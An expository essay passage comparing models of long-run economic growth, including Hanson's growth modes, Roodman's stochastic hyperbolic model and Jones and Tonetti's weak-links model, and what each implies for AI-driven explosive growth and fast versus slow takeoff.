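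*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a growth scenario based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI automates all work over twenty years and growth climbs from about 2% a year in 2026 to 18% in 2045. The paper also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, and an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that amounts to an extra 0.12% a year.

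The strongest argument for slow acceleration concerns tasks that machines cannot yet do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that every task is essential and that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. They call such tasks weak links. They use the same kind of formula that Hanson used to join growth modes, but with a negative exponent instead of a positive one, so the slower-growing part eventually determines overall growth, rather than the faster-growing part as in Hanson's fit.

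Suppose machines do 90% of equally important tasks, people do the other 10%, and machine output becomes unlimited. With a power of −1, total output can rise at most tenfold, because the human tasks limit it. Hanson's 1998 model has no such ceiling, because it multiplies inputs together. Even when he left a fifth of labour's weight with jobs that only humans can do, the doubling time rose only from 18 months to 27.

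Jones and Tonetti base their model on American data since 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industry had automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

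Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that even the faster scenario is too slow. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in that scenario, but the blogger expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30% by then. The blogger accepts much of Jones's framework and disagrees mainly about how soon machines will take over the weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these links.

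The table sets these results beside the extrapolation from past transitions.

| Source of the figure | Main assumption | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's growth modes, CES fit | The next jump resembles earlier ones | Seven-million-fold a year or more | 9 to 16 days |
| Hanson's machine labour model | Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| Scenario based on Korinek and Suh | Full automation by 2045 | 18% | 4.2 years |
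| Jones and Tonetti, faster case | The whole economy resembles the computer industry | 13% in 2040 | 5.7 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower case | Automation follows its historical pattern | 2.5% in 2075 | 28 years |

Even in the faster Jones and Tonetti case, the doubling time in 2040 would be 5.7 years. That is close to the 6.3 years Hanson assigned to a mature industrial economy, which is the starting point for the two-week calculation. Their model allows unlimited growth later, and any of these figures could be wrong, but none of the models in the table comes near a two-week doubling time by the date shown.

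### Why Hanson and Bostrom expect different things

Hanson and Bostrom both think machine intelligence could transform the world within a few years of its effects becoming visible. But Hanson expects the whole economy to speed up together, while Bostrom thinks one project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson's view comes from his reading of economic history. He writes that many things grow faster than the economy for a while but almost always slow down as they run into the limits of its total size. Very rarely, a faster process changes the rest of the economy so much that everything speeds up with it. In IEEE Spectrum he adds that most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use things. As a result, a system with many parts tends to improve smoothly, and the world economy most smoothly of all. He finds it unlikely that a single machine could make a series of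 breakthroughs unnoticed within a week and then take over the world. He expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains, which many firms could put to work.

*Industrial Revolution*, a collection of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. "Gradual" could mislead, because in Hanson's illustration a new mode becomes just noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. By Bostrom's definitions, a change that takes a few years is a moderate takeoff, not a slow one.

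Bostrom's argument in chapter 4 depends on a machine that does most of the research needed to improve itself. If such a machine existed, earlier transitions would be a poor guide to what would follow, because farms and factories didn't design their own successors. Hanson doubts that one project could do without everyone else's innovations for long enough to overtake the rest of the world.

The answer depends partly on whether AI research can sustain itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that AI progress keeps accelerating only if researchers both improve the capabilities of AI systems and lower the cost of running them. If capabilities don't improve, human researchers become the bottleneck. If running costs don't fall, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which is not enough to sustain exponential growth. For both kinds of improvement, each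 doubling of research effort must at least double the result, or progress eventually slows. A project that met these conditions with its own hardware would look like Bostrom's, while one that needed the world's chip factories to keep expanding would look more like part of Hanson's economy.

The history also supports Hanson less clearly than he suggests. Farming communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of the world's population, and industry enriched a few countries long before the rest. In both cases the leaders gained a great deal before others caught up. At Hanson's growth rates, a short lead could bring an even larger advantage. If a group's output doubled every two weeks, a three-month head start would make its output about 90 times that of an otherwise identical rival. Hanson's picture therefore requires new methods to spread through trade, copying or leaks almost as fast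 as the economy grows.

Yudkowsky, who argued against Hanson in 2008, expects no warning in economic statistics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes his main expectation, that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". On Hanson's account, growth should instead visibly speed up across the economy for a few years.

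## Separate jumps or one continuous acceleration

The main alternative to Hanson's growth modes is that economic history is one long acceleration, in which the economy grows faster because it has become larger. On this view, the transitions to farming and industry are parts of a single curve, and neither needs a separate explanation.

### How hyperbolic growth works

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

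$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^{B}$$

Here $y$ is world product, $s$ is a constant, and $B$ measures how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. Growth is exponential if $B$ is zero. For any $B$ above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

If $B$ is 0.55, each doubling takes $2^{-0.55}$, or 68%, as long as the last. World product doubled in the 19 years from 2000, so the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that 9, and the one after that 6. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 19 / (1 − 0.68), or about 60 years, so the curve reaches infinity around 2060. With a $B$ of 0.1, it would take about 280 years from 2000.

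The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas. In a 1993 paper on population and technical change, Michael Kremer combined this with the assumption that people live near subsistence, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. A population twice as large then improves technology twice as fast, and so grows twice as fast. That makes $B$ equal to 1, and Kremer's estimates from a million years of population figures were close to that.

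The same loop can run through investment. David Roodman gives an example in an essay for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Investment then raises every stock to two units. Doubling the ordinary inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is four. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds four units to each stock, which brings each stock to six and output to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first round and ninefold in the second. The acceleration depends on technology, because everyone can use the same idea at once.

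The best-known forecast of this kind came from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. In 1960 they fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, and it has now passed. The curve matched past estimates well but began to fail within a decade. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

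### Hanson's comparison

On either reading, growth is far faster today than it was in 5000 BC, so comparing the two ends of the record can't distinguish them. The readings differ on growth during the farming era. In Hanson's fit, world product doubled 7.6 times in that era. If farming was a single growth mode, growth should have been about as fast at the end as at the beginning. If growth was hyperbolic with a $B$ of 0.55, it should have been about 18 times as fast at the end.

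Hanson instead compared how well the curves fit the whole record. The best hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10%, reaches infinity in 2004, and fits recent decades very badly. Unless $B$ is above 1, the curve was already growing by at least 25% a year in 2000.

The comparison favours Hanson's formula because the CES combination has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbolic curve has three. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that a model with many more parameters should be expected to fit much better.

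Roodman added that Hanson never specifies how the errors should behave. Without that, any curve can be said to fit any data, because whatever it misses counts as error. A proper test requires an assumption about the errors, usually that each is independent of the last, and a check that it holds. The errors in Hanson's fit run in the same direction for centuries at a time, so they are not independent.

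A curve fixed to calendar dates also fits poorly after a delay. If a plague sets the economy back by two centuries, every later observation is late and counts as a new error. Hanson's result is good evidence against one smooth curve with fixed dates, but much weaker evidence against the idea that larger economies tend to grow faster.

### Roodman's model

Roodman wrote the most careful version of the hyperbolic model in June 2020 and posted it on arXiv in May 2026. It adds chance to the equation. Informally, the growth rate becomes $s\,y^{B} + \delta + \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is a steady gain or loss, such as depreciation, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock at each moment. A shock changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth. Roodman calculates how likely each observation is, given the one before it, and chooses the parameter values that make the whole series most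 likely.

The preferred series runs from 10,000 BC to 2019. It leaves out DeLong's adjustment for new goods, on the grounds that goods also improved before 1800. The estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations that start from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

That is earlier than the 2060 in the example above because the model predicts growth from the size of the economy rather than from its recent pace. A simple curve with the same $B$ that reached infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, whereas actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.6%.

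The date also depends on the data:

| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster | Population over 2,000 years | 2026 |
| Hanson's hyperbolic curve | World product, 2 million BC to 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, stopping in 2000 | World product from 10,000 BC | 2031 |
| Roodman, preferred | World product, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman, longest series | World product from 1 million BC | 2060 |
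| Roodman, population only | Population from 10,000 BC | 2175 |

Adding 19 years of data, from 2000 to 2019, made Roodman's date 16 years later. A date that recedes almost as fast as time passes deserves little trust. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something important at very high growth rates, such as natural resources or the time ideas take to spread, and doesn't treat it as a dated forecast. In one simulation where the economy can use up its resources, the explosion turns into a collapse.

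The estimate of $B$ is 11 standard errors above zero, which rules out a single constant growth rate for all of history, but Hanson never proposed one. One large jump around 1800 would also push the estimate above zero, so it doesn't show that the growth rate was already rising before then.

Roodman's check on individual dates is more informative about jumps. After fitting the model only to data up to 1700, Roodman simulated many paths forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. In the same test, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier growth. If the model were right, three given observations in a row would all be above the 90th percentile about one time in a thousand. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and has since written that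 accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

Even so, Roodman has two objections to Hanson's version of episodes. First, a sum of exponentials, read literally, implies that every later economy was already growing two million years ago, though Hanson's idea of a minimum scale avoids this. Second, the formula still gives output as a function of the date, whereas a theory of growth should explain how the present state of the economy leads to the next one. Roodman knows of no simple set of equations that does this and produces separate episodes.

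The other objection is that repeated jumps would also end in a singularity. Suppose a mode that doubles every 16 days lasts for eight doublings, or about four months. If each later mode also lasted eight doublings and grew 144 times as fast as the one before, all of them together would take less than a day. Hanson thought an infinite series of modes unreasonable and asked only whether there might be one more.

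This objection also shows how similar the two models are over long periods. In the CES fit, growth became 246 times as fast after 8.9 doublings of output, and 144 times as fast after another 7.6. A hyperbolic curve with a $B$ of about 0.9 would give the same increases over the same doublings. Hanson's modes in effect approximate such a curve in steps, and the dispute is about whether growth accelerated in separate jumps or continuously.

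### Garfinkel's case against a long acceleration

The researcher Ben Garfinkel looked for the slope in the premodern data and found almost no sign of it. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), he argues that the data are too poor to support the claim that growth was hyperbolic before the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for example, seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population estimates up to 1700, the confidence interval for $B$ ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

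That interval includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, but excludes the value of 1 that Kremer's theory predicts, which Garfinkel had mostly been testing. Roodman replied, and Garfinkel agreed, that what matters is whether $B$ is above zero, since any positive value leads to infinity in finite time. The top of the interval is close to Roodman's estimate, so the premodern figures are compatible with exponential growth and very nearly compatible with Roodman's model.

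Christiano showed that one of the main pieces of evidence for a long acceleration depends on a few ancient population estimates. If the population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. The usual estimates for that earlier period imply growth of only about fiftyfold, so growth must have sped up well before industrialization. But if the population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it by about 100 over the earlier period, and ordinary errors in the estimates could explain the gap between 100 and 50. Christiano accepted that the estimate for 1 AD could easily be wrong by enough to matter, which removes this evidence.

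Garfinkel also used archaeological studies that infer a region's population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains found there. These studies often find a sudden surge in population, which they usually link to the start of intensive farming. The surges came in different millennia in different places. Roodman called this the best part of the essay because it suggests that farming, like industry, brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

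Christiano was not persuaded. Random variation around a smooth growth trend also produces surges, and two curves joined at a convenient point will fit most of them. The method may also be unreliable precisely when people change how they live, because they then leave different things behind. Garfinkel estimated about a one-in-three chance that these data are almost useless for the question.

With so little evidence, each side relied on what it found plausible beforehand. Christiano preferred continuous acceleration because it is simpler. Garfinkel preferred a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, partly because most prominent economic historians describe it that way. If population drives innovation, it is odd that so much key innovation happened in Britain, when China had about 30 times as many people and made little technical progress. Preindustrial economies also got nearly all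 their energy from plants, which limited production until people turned to fossil fuels.

Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because they would all have to change together. Garfinkel replied that one may have led to another. The economic historian Robert Allen, for example, argues that trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal together made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

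Christiano accepted that farming could have caused a real jump. Total food is the food people find plus the food they grow, and growth speeds up once the second part outgrows the first. This is Hanson's plain sum of exponentials with two terms. For industry, Christiano thought a small region growing much faster than the rest of the world could make a smooth process look abrupt in world totals.

The dispute remains unresolved, and Garfinkel concluded that the two readings were "at least comparably plausible". The evidence for a sharp acceleration in the nineteenth century is better than the evidence about earlier growth. This favours a jump to industry, but it does little to show that farming economies grew at a steady rate, as Hanson's model requires.

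### The slowdown since the 1960s

Growth in recent decades is a problem for both readings. Hanson's curve and Roodman's both rise through the late twentieth century, when actual growth was falling. AI Impacts fitted DeLong's series with a $B$ of 0.5 to 0.75 and found that the trend from 1300 to 1950 implied infinite growth before 2000.

Slower population growth is the obvious explanation. Higher output had supported more people, who produced more ideas and so raised output further, but this loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. The fall in population growth since 1968 has also directly cut annual growth in world product by about one percentage point, which is most of the slowdown from 4.8% in the 1950s and 1960s to 3.6% this century. AI Impacts adds that a limit set by human fertility might no longer apply if machines could replace human labour.

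This explanation preserves the theory behind hyperbolic growth but undermines its forecast. If people stopped turning extra output into extra researchers around 1960, there is no reason to expect hyperbolic growth until something restores that link.

Roodman argues that steady growth is the harder thing to explain. American output per head has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, usually technology, grows at a constant rate. Population is the most natural candidate for that input, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per head hardly changed.

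Productivity may not even grow exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. (This is Callum Jones, not the Jones of the weak-links model.) If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only about 1% after sixty years, because the same amount was being added to a larger total.

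They tested this by forecasting productivity ten years ahead with an additive and an exponential model. For the United States, the additive model's typical error was about a third smaller. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% chance of being the better one, but by the end of the data that probability had fallen close to zero. The additive model also did better in 22 of 23 countries. Hyperbolic growth curves upwards even more steeply than exponential growth, so a hyperbolic model would presumably have done worse still over the same decades.

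The additive pattern has breaks, however. American productivity began to rise in much larger steps in the 1930s, and Jones and colleagues cite evidence of earlier breaks around 1650 and 1830. This looks like a series of growth modes, but growth within each mode is linear rather than exponential, and the dates are very different from Hanson's. Neither model could have predicted the break of the 1930s. The finding is strong evidence about how productivity grows between breaks, but it provides almost no evidence about when the next break will come or how large it will be. It also covers only productivity, while world product depends on population and capital as well.

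### What each reading implies for a future acceleration

If growth is hyperbolic and the slowdown is temporary, the economy normally grows faster as it gets larger. The acceleration should then be visible as it builds, with each doubling of output taking perhaps two-thirds as long as the last. If falling birth rates caused the slowdown, the trend resumes only when higher output can again produce more researchers, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible way to do that.

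If growth comes in jumps, its present steadiness is little guide to the future, because growth within a mode is supposed to be steady. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more at some point above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions. The additive reading is the least favourable to acceleration, because it implies that percentage productivity growth should keep falling slowly until another break makes the yearly increases larger.

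In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky concludes that the case for explosive growth through AI would be somewhat weaker but would survive if the hyperbolic reading turned out to be wrong. The main argument for an explosion comes from economic theory, in which machines that could do both research and production would restart the loop from output to ideas, whatever shape growth had in the past.
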